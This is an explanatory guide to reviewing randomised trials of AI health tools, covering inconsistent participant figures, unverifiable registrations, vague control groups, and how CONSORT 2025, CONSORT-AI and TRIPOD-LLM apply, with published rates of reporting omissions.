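# Checking clinical trials of AI health tools: inconsistent figures, unverifiable registrations and undescribed control groups

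## What reviewers of AI health trials check, and why

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants by chance to an intervention or a comparison condition. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the intervention caused it. Researchers have tested drugs this way for decades and now also test AI health tools, such as software that reads scans, advises clinicians or talks to patients. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) found 86 such trials of AI tools published between January 2018 and November 2023, 63 of them since the start of 2021. In 70 of the 86 (81%), the trialists reported a favourable result on their main measure, but Han and colleagues thought publication bias was likely, meaning that trials with disappointing results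 tend to go unpublished.

Doctors and health services that want to act on the result of an AI health trial usually have only the written report to go on. Three faults in a report should make them pause: inconsistent figures, a registration number that matches no record or belongs to a different study, and a control group described too vaguely to interpret.

### The parts of a trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, for example, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, called arms (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the intervention arm, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists spot cancers. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the standard practice. The care that the control arm receives is called the comparator, and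 every result of a trial is relative to it.

The primary outcome is the result that researchers name in advance as the main test of the intervention. In MASAI it was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and the result met that criterion because the upper confidence limit of 1.18 was below 1.20. Naming the outcome in advance matters because a trial yields dozens of results, and a researcher who chose afterwards could pick one that looked favourable by chance.

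Gommers and colleagues left 19 women out of the analysis, so the two arms should add up to 105,915. Papers normally show this arithmetic in a participant flow diagram, a chart of how many participants were at each stage from screening through allocation and follow-up to analysis.

The researchers also registered their plan as NCT04838756 on ClinicalTrials.gov, a trial registry, or public database of trial plans. Each trial's entry, called its registry record, shows its dates, planned outcomes and history of changes. Registration is prospective if it happens by the time the first participant enrols. Later registration is weaker evidence that the plan came before the data.

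### What the AI does, and what chance assigns

MASAI randomised women, but other trials randomise scans, clinicians or whole clinics. A reader who mistakes the unit of randomisation will misread the paper's counts.

Of the 86 early trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, 59 evaluated deep learning on medical images or video, many of them in endoscopy. Fifty-eight of the 86 compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, 20 compared AI with routine care, and only eight compared AI directly with a clinician.

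In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomised 3,495 stored heart scans, 1,740 to an AI and 1,755 to sonographers, for a first measurement of how well the heart pumps. A sonographer normally makes this measurement, and a cardiologist then corrects it. In the trial, cardiologists who did not know the source substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The scans came from 3,035 patients, so the same person could appear in both arms. A reader who mistakes the number of scans for the number of patients will wrongly think the two totals contradict each other.

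Trials of decision support for clinicians need to randomise clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician cannot realistically switch between having the advice and not having it without carrying over what they learned from it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a tool built on the language model GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. The tool read what the clinician typed into the patient's record and showed a green signal if it found no issues, yellow for minor issues and red for critical concerns. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma), and each patient followed their clinician's allocation. This design is called a cluster-randomised trial. Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number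 of unrelated patients. To allow for this, the researchers planned for a "design effect" of 1.5, meaning half as many patients again as a trial that randomised individual patients would have needed.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised general practices rather than individual patients, assigning 205 British practices with some 1.55 million registered patients to AI stethoscopes or routine care. Practices with the device diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Yet Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an Imperial College London news article, reported nearly twice as many new heart failure cases among patients whom doctors examined with the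 device as among patients whom they did not. Both findings can be true, but only the first comes from a randomised comparison. In the second, doctors chose which patients to examine with the device, and they probably used it when they already suspected something.

Researchers can usually randomise individuals when testing chatbots that patients use themselves. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to a therapy app with a chatbot or a digital workbook with the same exercises, in a 3:2 ratio.

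### Completeness, bias and trustworthiness

Complete reporting, an unbiased design and believable data are separate requirements, and a trial that meets one may not meet the others.

Reviewers check a report's completeness against a reporting guideline, such as CONSORT 2025 for randomised trials or TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models. These guidelines list what a paper must include, but they don't test whether it is true. Risk of bias is the chance that a trial's design or conduct distorted its result, assuming that the report is truthful. Trustworthiness is whether the reported methods and data are believable at all. Someone who invents a trial can also invent flawless randomisation and blinding, so the trial would score well for both completeness and bias. This is one reason why Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) built *INSPECT-SR*, a separate tool for judging trustworthiness.

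The chatbot trial by McFadyen and colleagues falls short mainly on bias. They report it fully, describing the workbook in detail, comparing its features with the app's in a table and accounting for everyone they randomised. But the participants knew which arm they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hopes for a new app could have affected the scores. Such hopes should have favoured the app, yet the two arms did about equally well on anxiety and depression, so this probably did little harm to that finding. The researchers also dropped nine people after randomisation, all from the workbook arm. Two procedural lapses bear on the trial's trustworthiness, though neither gives much reason to doubt that the data are real. The entry thresholds were one point lower than the registered ones, which the researchers disclose and attribute to an error in carrying out the protocol, and they registered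 the trial on 10 June 2024, five days after inviting participants.

Unreliable trial data can have large consequences, and the best-known cases come from outside AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, systematic reviews, which pool all the eligible trials on a question, suggested that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. Bero reports in *Trustworthiness of studies included in systematic reviews* that when reviewers assessed the integrity of the 18 eligible trials, they excluded seven, and the remaining 11 showed no benefit. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed a recommendation on the "fetal pillow", a device for use in caesarean births, after a journal retracted a trial of it. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that even the trial's abstract appears to contain statistical anomalies.

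### What the warning signs can hide

Figures may disagree because participants were unaccounted for after randomisation, because the researchers ran a different analysis from the one they planned, or because someone invented data. The cause may also be a typing error. In one inconsequential example, He and colleagues give the difference between 6.29 and 7.23 as 0.96 in their abstract but correctly as 0.94 in their table.

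*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) contains a mismatch that matters more. According to the abstract, the researchers randomised 185 people. According to the methods, they enrolled 185, lost 38 who did not complete a usable first questionnaire on time, and randomised the other 147. Losing the 38 before randomisation would not bias the comparison, but if they left afterwards, the groups may no longer have been alike. The most likely explanation is loose wording in the abstract, but only the researchers can confirm it.

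A trial's design can explain some apparent contradictions. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without, yet the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the AI, though not statistically significantly. The statistical model accounts for differences between clinicians and between clinics, and some clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two arms: one supplied 1,088 to the AI arm and 401 to the control arm, another 90 and 585. Adjustment can reverse the direction of a small difference in such data. The design doesn't explain another discrepancy in the same paper. Agweyu and colleagues state in their methods that patients affected by protocol deviations stayed in the main analysis, but report in their results that they removed 254 of them from it. They removed similar numbers from each arm, 130 and 124, so the conclusion probably survives,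 but the discrepancy is still a question for the authors.

If a reader cannot verify a trial's registration number, the researchers may have written no plan before they saw the results, or they may have changed the primary outcome and wanted to hide it. At worst, the trial may never have taken place. The cause can also be far more mundane, such as an author dropping a digit or the reader searching the wrong database. Agweyu and colleagues registered in the Pan-African Clinical Trials Registry, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, used the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry. A reader who knows only ClinicalTrials.gov could easily conclude that neither record exists.

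A vaguely described control group can hide how easy the comparison was. Kuta and colleagues tested their therapy chatbot against two control groups. The chatbot reduced depression scores by 0.47 standard deviations, on one of two depression scales, compared with people who only filled in questionnaires. There was practically no difference between its users and people who simply talked to ChatGPT. If the paper had reported a single "control group" without saying which, readers couldn't have told whether the therapy design added anything.

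Both arms of the trial by Li and colleagues used the chatbot. The intervention arm also got short teaching modules beforehand, and its participants then showed better awareness of their health needs. Li and colleagues explain that they could not include a usual-care arm because doctors were in short supply and reluctant to record their routine practice. A hurried reader could still take the trial as proof that the chatbot is better than usual care, which the trial did not test.

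According to the review protocol *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (2026), researchers define comparators inconsistently and often compare an engaging chatbot with as little as some educational material, which can bias the estimated effect. Incomplete descriptions of control groups often have innocent causes, though. Journals limit length, usual care differs from clinic to clinic, and authors forget that foreign readers don't know what a local clinic offers.

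A warning sign is therefore a reason to question the study. Cochrane, which sets much of the standard for systematic reviews in medicine, calls a study problematic if there are "serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings". Bero, Cochrane's senior research integrity editor, says the definition does not consider intent and applies to studies, not researchers; a false accusation can have severe consequences. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that a concern about trustworthiness is not an accusation of misconduct, since honest error can ruin a trial as thoroughly as fraud.

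### Who checks, and in what order

What a person can check depends on which documents that person can get, and access varies between journals.

| Who checks | What they can usually see | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviewer | The manuscript, its supplements and the registry record; often the protocol | Put questions to the authors through the editor |
| Journal editor | The same, plus correspondence and whatever data or ethics papers the authors supply on request | Hold, reject, correct or retract the paper |
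| Systematic reviewer | The published paper, other papers on the same trial, the registry record and its history, any retraction notice | Write to the authors, leave the trial out of the review, alert the journal |
| Reader | The published paper or only its abstract, and the registry record | Decline to rely on the result, write to the authors or the journal |

Hardly anyone outside the research team sees patient-level data at the start, so most checks have to rely on the paper and the registry. Agweyu and colleagues, who are more open than most, put their protocol and analysis plan online but keep the full patient records private, and promise a de-identified dataset within 12 months of publication. The timing of checks also matters, because only peer reviewers and editors can prevent a problematic trial from being published. As Wilkinson and colleagues note, systematic reviewers can only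 keep it out of their own review.

Wilkinson and colleagues advise systematic reviewers to judge trustworthiness before they assess risk of bias or extract any data, so that they don't waste work on a trial they will later exclude. The quick and decisive checks come first. Searching for a retraction notice or an expression of concern takes a few minutes and may be enough to exclude the trial. (A peer reviewer with an unpublished manuscript has no notice to look for and can start with the registration number.) The reviewer then checks the registration number, compares the registry record with the paper, and compares participant counts across the abstract, text, tables and flow diagram. Recalculating statistics is slower and comes after these checks. Reviewers need to examine the description of the control group before they interpret the size of the effect. They will notice missing information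 along the way, and asking the authors for all of it in one letter saves everyone time. A reviewer who finds a serious and well-founded concern can stop at any point.

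## Which reporting standard applies and what it requires

A reviewer can call information missing only if the authors should have reported it, which depends on the study's design. For randomised trials, the standard is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist last updated in 2025. A trial of an AI tool also falls under CONSORT-AI, one of many extensions that add items for particular kinds of trial.

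### Choosing the standard by design

A study's design determines which guideline applies, even though several other guidelines have "AI" or "LLM" (large language model) in their names. If the tool was assigned at random, the study is a randomised trial and its report falls under CONSORT, whether the tool is an image classifier or a chatbot.

| What the researchers did | Guideline |
| --- | --- |
| Randomised patients, clinicians or clinics to an AI tool or a comparator | CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI |
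| Wrote the protocol for such a trial | SPIRIT 2025 with SPIRIT-AI |
| Developed, tuned, prompted or evaluated a language model | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Assessed the health information that a chatbot gives | CHART |
| Tried out an AI decision aid at an early stage, before a full trial | DECIDE-AI |
| Measured how accurately an AI diagnoses a condition | STARD-AI |
| Developed or validated a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome | TRIPOD+AI |

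The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) matches guidelines to stages of development, which shows that one tool can fall under several of these rows over time. A tool's makers might report its accuracy under STARD-AI, a pilot under DECIDE-AI and the eventual trial under CONSORT.

Some trial reports cite a reporting standard meant for a different type of study. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. Three of the reports cited SQUIRE, which is for quality improvement projects, and one cited STROBE, which is for observational studies.

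More than one extension may also apply to a trial. The Swedish breast-screening trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading, so both CONSORT-AI and the extension for non-inferiority trials apply. The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians, so it needs the extension for cluster trials. The therapy chatbot trial with two control groups needs the extension for trials with several arms.

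In a randomised trial of a chatbot, TRIPOD-LLM covers the model and supplements CONSORT and CONSORT-AI, which cover the experiment, but does not replace them. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) wrote *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model. That includes randomised trials, and one of their own examples is a trial by Goh and colleagues of whether access to a chatbot affects clinicians' diagnostic reasoning. But TRIPOD-LLM has no items on how the researchers generated and concealed the random sequence, who knew the allocation, or how many people each arm lost. Ko and colleagues note that none of the guidelines for generative AI specifically targets randomised trials.

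### CONSORT 2025

The first CONSORT statement appeared in 1996 with a half-page checklist, according to the BMJ editorial *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*. It was revised in 2001 and 2010. To produce the current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) collected published criticisms of the 2010 checklist, surveyed 317 people about possible changes and discussed the results with 30 invited experts. The new checklist has 30 items and comes with a template for the participant flow diagram. An expanded version detailing the elements of each item is 12 pages long.

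Seven new items cover data sharing; the authors' conflicts of interest; patient and public involvement; eligibility criteria for sites and for the people who deliver the intervention; the assessment of harms; who is included in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data; and how the intervention and comparator were actually delivered. A new open science section near the top brings together registration, access to the protocol and analysis plan, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest.

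Item 2 requires the name of the registry, the trial's registration number with a web link, and the date of registration. The 2010 version required only the name and number. With the link, readers don't have to guess which database to search, and they can compare the date with the recruitment dates in item 23a to see whether the trial was registered before recruitment began. Item 3 covers where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Item 10 requires authors to report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned.

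Item 14 makes it harder to change an outcome unnoticed. Authors must define each outcome by four features: the variable they measured, the form in which they analysed it (such as the final value or the change from the start), how they summarised it for the group (such as a median or a proportion), and the time point. A primary outcome given only as "depression" specifies none of these, so a researcher could try several questionnaires and dates and report the most favourable combination without departing from the stated plan.

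**Participant numbers.** For each arm, authors must report how many participants they randomly assigned, how many received the intended intervention and how many they analysed for the primary outcome (item 22a). They must also report losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons (22b). If the therapy chatbot trial had been reported strictly under both items, readers would know when the 38 people in dispute left it.

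Item 26 distinguishes the number of participants included in an analysis from the number with data available at that time point, which readers often confuse. Suppose researchers randomise 100 people to the control arm and 20 never complete the final questionnaire. A table may correctly give 100 as analysed and 80 as having data if the statisticians estimated the missing scores or used a model that allows for missing data. They should explain the method under item 21c and define who belongs in each analysis under 21b, because otherwise the difference between the two numbers looks like an error.

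**The control group.** CONSORT 2010 covered each group's intervention, as planned and as delivered, in a single item, which CONSORT 2025 splits in two. Item 13 covers the intervention and the comparator "with sufficient details to allow replication", and item 24a covers what participants actually received: who delivered it, how well participants adhered and whether it was delivered as intended. Item 24b adds the other care each group received during the trial. In a trial of a therapy chatbot, that could include medication or sessions with a human therapist, either of which could shrink or exaggerate the difference between the groups.

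Describing the control group only as "usual care" fails item 13, because nobody could replicate the control condition from that description. A paper can also describe the planned control condition in full and still fail item 24a by not reporting what the control group actually received.

The companion guideline for protocols is SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), first published in 2013. The SPIRIT and CONSORT groups merged after a meeting in 2020 and published both updates together in 2025. SPIRIT 2025 has 34 items, many with wording that matches CONSORT 2025, so a reviewer can now compare much of a protocol with the paper almost line by line. A protocol may also explain the choice of comparator when the paper does not, because the SPIRIT 2013 checklist included this explanation and CONSORT 2025 has no separate item for it.

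There is reasonable evidence that CONSORT improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 16,604 trials, in which reports were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove endorsement caused the difference. Journals that care about reporting may be both more likely to endorse CONSORT and better at editing.

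### CONSORT-AI

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues had few published results to learn from when they wrote *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). They searched ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2019 and found 316 registered AI trials, only seven of which had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items, put them to experts in two survey rounds, and kept those that won at least 80% of the votes at a meeting of 31 people. The final guidelines add 14 items for authors to report to those on the main checklist.

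Some of the 14 items are basic. Authors must say in the title or abstract that the intervention uses AI, name the type of model and state its intended use. They must also explain where it fits into patients' care and who is meant to use it, give the eligibility criteria for participants, and describe the equipment and any local adjustments each site needed. The other items cover what the AI received, what it produced and what people did with the result.

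Item 5(i) requires authors to state which version of the algorithm they used. Liu and colleagues explain that this should include whether earlier supporting studies used the same version and whether it changed during the trial. If the algorithm is updated halfway through, early and late participants receive different interventions under the same name.

**Input data (items 4a(ii), 5(ii) and 5(iii)).** Input data are what the AI analyses, such as a mammogram or laboratory results. Authors must state the minimum quality they required, how they acquired and selected the data, and how they handled poor or missing data.

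These items can explain a puzzling participant count. A patient may meet every criterion for a trial but have a scan too blurred for the AI to read. If the researchers took the scan before randomisation, they can exclude the patient from enrolment. If they took it afterwards, the patient has already joined an arm, and Liu and colleagues count this as an exclusion from the analysis. Such exclusions can also bias the result. If the AI arm drops patients with blurred scans while radiologists in the control arm read equally poor ones, the two arms no longer contain similar patients.

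Item 5(iv), on human-AI interaction, requires authors to report whether people handled the input data and what expertise they needed. For example, an endoscopist might choose which video clips to give a polyp detector. If the paper leaves out the instructions for this step, a reader can't tell whether a missed polyp was due to the software or a badly chosen clip.

**The output and its use (items 5(v) and 5(vi)).** Authors should specify what the AI produced, such as a diagnosis, a probability or an alarm, and how it contributed to decisions. In the Kenyan trial, the output was the coloured signal, and the clinicians' response to it belongs under 5(vi). Liu and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector that outputs a probability. Its trial report should give the probability that led doctors to remove the lesion.

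**Errors and access.** Item 19 requires authors to report any analysis of the AI's performance errors and how they identified those errors, or to explain why they did no such analysis. An average result can hide rare, serious mistakes. Item 25 requires authors to state whether and how others can access the AI or its code, and under what restrictions.

None of the 14 items mentions the comparator, so a reviewer who works from the one-page checklist will miss two points that appear only in the explanations. Under 5(iii), Liu and colleagues write that authors should report poor-quality data for the control arm too where relevant, since a bad scan also hampers a radiologist. Under 5(vi), they want an equivalent account of the information the comparator produced and how clinicians used it.

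#### How well it fits language models

CONSORT-AI predates today's chatbots. Liu and colleagues recognised that most medical AI at the time detected, diagnosed or triaged disease, and that this had probably shaped the guideline's items. They expected to revisit the guideline as "AI as therapy" emerged. They also left out systems that continuously learn from new data, because they lacked real examples in health care.

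Ko and colleagues tested how well CONSORT-AI fits these trials by checking every report in their review against its 14 items. In 73 of the 74 reports, the AI was a language model, and its input was text produced during the trial, often by the participants. The items on input data fit badly because a patient's typed question has no equivalent of the minimum resolution that researchers can set for a scan. CONSORT-AI also has no item for some other information that a replication would need, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything) and the inference settings (which control such things as how much randomness goes into the answers).

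Ko and colleagues distinguish three causes of gaps in a chatbot trial's report: the authors neglected an item, the item doesn't suit the technology, or no item covers the information. A reviewer can fairly criticize the authors only for neglecting an item. In the other two cases, the reviewer should still request any information needed to understand the trial, but should not call the gap a breach of CONSORT-AI.

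#### Whether it matches CONSORT 2025

CONSORT-AI still follows the numbering of CONSORT 2010, and no revision appears to have been published. In August 2026, the EQUATOR Network, which keeps the main catalogue of health reporting guidelines, listed no revision in *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* or *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*. Its lists may be incomplete, so a revision could be under way without being listed. Ko and colleagues still used the 2020 CONSORT-AI items in October 2026.

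Other extensions have moved faster. A team registered an update of the non-inferiority extension in May 2025, and *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of dog-assisted interventions* (2026) already builds on the 2025 statements. *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, a commentary on the 2025 update by Moher, Boutron and colleagues, says that the group in charge of CONSORT plans to contact the developers of existing extensions about updating them. The group also wants fewer extensions, because too many confuse authors. That could work against the separate extension for generative AI that Ko and colleagues would like.

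Hopewell and colleagues recommend using the existing extensions alongside CONSORT 2025 until a revision appears. CONSORT-AI and CONSORT 2025 number their items differently, which can cause confusion. Item 5 covers the intervention in CONSORT-AI but funding and conflicts of interest in CONSORT 2025. Item 19 covers the AI's errors in CONSORT-AI but access to the randomisation sequence in CONSORT 2025, and item 25 covers access to the AI in CONSORT-AI but the table of participants' characteristics in CONSORT 2025. By subject, CONSORT-AI's items 4a, 4b, 5, 19 and 25 correspond most closely to CONSORT 2025's items 12a, 11, 13, 27 and 4, respectively. Reviewers should name the guideline as well as the item number when writing to authors.

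The protocol version, SPIRIT-AI, has the same problem because it is based on SPIRIT 2013. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues developed it together with CONSORT-AI and describe it in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). It adds 15 items, one of which, a description of the existing evidence for the tool, has no counterpart in CONSORT-AI.

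### TRIPOD-LLM

TRIPOD began in 2015 as a guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. Gallifant and colleagues adapted its AI version, TRIPOD+AI, to language models. They say their checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, but the checklist in their paper has 49 separate entries. This discrepancy is harmless, but it is the kind that reviewers look for in trials.

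Some of the checklist's subitems apply only to certain research designs or model tasks. The four designs are building or substantially retraining a model, studying methods, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model within health care. The tasks include summarising records, answering questions, and conversing as a chatbot. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study.

A trial in a clinic naturally belongs to the design "LLM evaluation in healthcare settings". The subitems on the protocol (14c), registration (14d), and the flow of patients or records through the study (16a) apply to this design. Gallifant and colleagues assign 6c, on the prompts and inference settings used to generate text, only to the other three designs. But the designs can overlap, and a reviewer can reasonably treat a chatbot trial as also being an ordinary evaluation of a model, in which case 6c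 applies.

For the model, authors give the name, the version and the last date of training (6a). A product name is rarely enough, because companies release successive versions under the same name. If the model is closed, meaning outsiders can't inspect or keep a copy of it, authors also give the date they ran it (7c). Gallifant and colleagues add in their discussion that authors should say whether the model stayed fixed or could change during data collection. Otherwise, a trial that uses a commercial chatbot and recruits for a year may have tested several models without anyone noticing.

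In every study that used prompts, authors should describe how they designed and selected them (subitem 9a) and what data they used to develop them (9b). Small changes in a prompt's wording can considerably alter a model's performance, so a trial of "a chatbot based on GPT-4o" is hard to interpret without the prompt that turned the general model into the tool being tested.

Authors should explain how they compared the model with other models, humans or benchmarks (7e). If people judged the answers, authors should report the judges' qualifications, their instructions and how closely they agreed (7d). They should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in testing (5c), which helps readers spot test questions that the model may have seen in training.

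TRIPOD-LLM has no subitems specific to the chatbot task, and Gallifant and colleagues point to CHART as a complementary guideline for chatbots. They also treat TRIPOD-LLM as a living document, and a panel is due to consider changes every three months, so a reviewer should check which version the authors followed.

### Matching the warning signs to the items

| Warning sign | CONSORT 2025 | AI guidelines | What no item covers |
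| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figures that disagree | 21b, 21c: who is in each analysis, and missing data; 22a, 22b: numbers randomised, treated and analysed, and losses with reasons; 26: numbers and results for each outcome | CONSORT-AI 4a(ii), 5(iii): exclusions for unusable input data; TRIPOD-LLM 16a, 16d: flow of participants and numbers in each analysis | Whether the abstract, text, tables and diagram agree, and whether the statistics follow from the data |
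| A registration number that leads nowhere or to another study | 2: registry, number, link and date; 3: protocol and analysis plan; 10: changes after the start; 14: full definition of outcomes | TRIPOD-LLM 14c, 14d: protocol and registration; nothing added in CONSORT-AI | Whether the number leads to this trial, and whether the record matches the paper |
| A control group too vague to interpret | 13: comparator as planned; 24a: comparator as delivered; 24b: other care in each group | CONSORT-AI, in the explanations of 5(iii) and 5(vi); TRIPOD-LLM 7e: how the researchers compared the model with humans or other models | Whether the comparator was a fair choice, and whether the control group really received what the paper describes |

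### Why a completed checklist verifies nothing

Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed checklist with their manuscript, so peer reviewers will often find one among the supplementary files. Authors fill in the CONSORT form themselves, entering a page number for each item under the heading "Reported on page no." The page number shows where the authors believe they have addressed the item, but it is not evidence that the passage is adequate or true.

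Authors could enter a page number for item 2 even if the registration number on that page belongs to another study. They could do the same for item 22a if the numbers on the page don't add up, and for item 13 if the page has only the words "standard care". Authors can also satisfy some items by admitting a weakness. For example, subitem 14d of TRIPOD-LLM accepts a statement that the study was not registered, which is honest and complete reporting of an unregistered trial.

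Hopewell and colleagues, who developed CONSORT 2025, write that it "is not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". Gallifant and colleagues make the same point about TRIPOD-LLM, which they developed. Citing a guideline doesn't guarantee complete reporting either. In Ko and colleagues' review, the trial reports that cited CONSORT-AI still fell short on about a third of its applicable items.

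Reviewers also can't assume the journal has checked the form. Moher and colleagues say it is unclear whether staff at journals that endorse the guidelines read every completed checklist, sample a few or ignore them all.

The form saves time as an index, because a reviewer can go straight to the pages listed for items 2, 13, 22, 24 and 26. If the information is missing from a listed page, the reviewer can ask the authors for it. Entries marked "not applicable" are also worth checking, particularly those for losses after randomisation and the control group's care.

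## What published AI trials leave out

An omission that is common in reports of AI trials tells a reviewer less about a particular trial than a rare one does. Reviewers therefore need base rates, meaning how often published reports leave out each detail. Several teams have measured these rates by scoring AI trials against each CONSORT-AI item.

### Early reviews

Two such reviews appeared in September 2022. In one, *Quality of reporting of randomised controlled trials of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Shahzad, Ayub and Siddiqui (2022) graded 42 trials from 2015 to 2021 against a 43-item checklist. Only two items were fully reported in every trial, and eight of the 42 reports left out more than half of the items.

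Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, assessed 41 trials on 11 of the AI-specific items. No trial met all 11, and only 13 met at least eight. In 38 of the trials, the researchers did not assess poor-quality or missing input data, and in 38 they did not analyse the AI's errors. Thirty-seven reports had no statement about access to the code or algorithm. Only 11 gave the participants' race or ethnicity, which readers need to judge whether a tool would work as well on their own patients.

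These figures are a poor standard for judging a manuscript written today. CONSORT-AI came out in September 2020, and 25 of the 41 trials that Plana and colleagues assessed appeared before 2021, so most of those researchers wrote their reports without it.

### Trials reported after CONSORT-AI

A later systematic review was a fairer test, because it covered only trials submitted to a journal after CONSORT-AI came out. The team, which worked with CONSORT-AI's developers, searched the literature in September 2022 and found 65 trials. Twenty-four came from China and 12 from the United States. AI assistance for endoscopy was the most common intervention, with 13 trials, and only seven tested chatbots.

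The team scored each report on 51 items, the 14 specific to AI and 37 from the general 2010 checklist. The median report met 90% of them, and the middle half of the reports scored between 77% and 94%. The median was 86% for the AI items and 92% for the general ones.

All 65 reports described the AI's intended use, its output and how the output contributed to decisions. But only 20% gave the algorithm's version, and 42% stated whether others could access the AI or its code. Only 31% stated where to find the full protocol. For the other 69%, a reviewer has little besides the registry record to compare with the paper. About half (51%) stated who generated the random sequence, who enrolled participants and who assigned them to the arms. Eighteen reports gave no details of blinding. The team also found gaps in the registration details, the sample size calculations and the reporting of harms.

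The 65 trials appeared in 52 journals. By May 2023, only three of these journals mentioned CONSORT-AI, the checklist that covers AI-specific details, in their instructions to authors. *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology* required it, and *Ophthalmology Science* recommended it. By comparison, 28 of the 52 required the general CONSORT checklist.

Ten of the 65 reports cited CONSORT-AI, and their median score was 96%. The 41 that cited no reporting guideline had a median of 84%. The only two reports with a perfect score were the two in journals that required CONSORT-AI. Two reports are very weak evidence that a requirement works. As with the general CONSORT checklist, the link between citing a guideline and fuller reporting may not be causal. Still, a peer reviewer should assume that nobody at the journal has yet asked which version of the AI the researchers tested.

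### Trials in primary care

Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, searched for trial reports and protocols up to November 2024. They found 19 reports and 21 protocols from 35 trials, five of which had both. They scored only the AI-specific items, marking each yes or no. The reports met 65% of the CONSORT-AI items (172 of 266) and the protocols met 68% of the SPIRIT-AI items (214 of 315).

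All 19 reports explained the AI's intended use and how the researchers fitted it into the trial setting. Twelve gave the AI's version and 13 described how the researchers acquired and selected the input data, but only five gave eligibility criteria for those data. Three covered access to the AI or its code. Only two described the handling of poor-quality input, and only two covered error analysis. With so few reports, the percentages are rough. Two out of 19 is 11%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 33%.

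The protocols had much the same gaps. Of the 21, two set out a procedure for poor-quality input, five covered the analysis of errors and three covered access. This suggests that some omissions begin at the planning stage, since researchers who never decided what to do with an unreadable scan have no procedure to report. A reviewer who checks the protocol for one of these details will often not find it.

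Zhong and colleagues also checked whether reports of trials with positive results were more complete than the others. They found no significant difference on any item, but with a sample of 19 they could have detected only a very large one.

### Trials of language models

The most recent figures on how completely trials are reported come from Ko and colleagues, who reviewed 74 reports of generative AI trials published up to April 2026. They counted an item as reported only if the paper covered every element of it. Overall, the papers reported 49% of the applicable items. The nine that cited CONSORT-AI reported 64%, and the other 65 reported 47%.

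Of the 74 reports, 73 stated what the AI was for and 70 stated what it produced. Only 17 fully reported the version, and many gave just a general label such as "GPT-4". The system prompt was included in only 20. None fully described how poor-quality input was handled, but this reporting item is hard to apply to a conversation.

Omitting a model's settings from a trial report can matter as much as omitting its version. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o the same four emergency medicine cases while varying its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness. When the model had the physical examination findings, its leading diagnosis was always correct at a temperature of 0 and correct 89.4% of the time at 1.0. The average number of different diagnoses it produced over the repetitions rose from 4.5 at the lower temperature to about 26 at the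 higher one. Two trials could therefore use the same model at different temperatures and test noticeably different interventions.

Completeness also depended on who used the tool. All 23 reports of tools for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions or care, compared with six of the 38 reports of tools for patients and the public. Those 38 reports often left out what instructions, if any, people received for interpreting the chatbot's answers.

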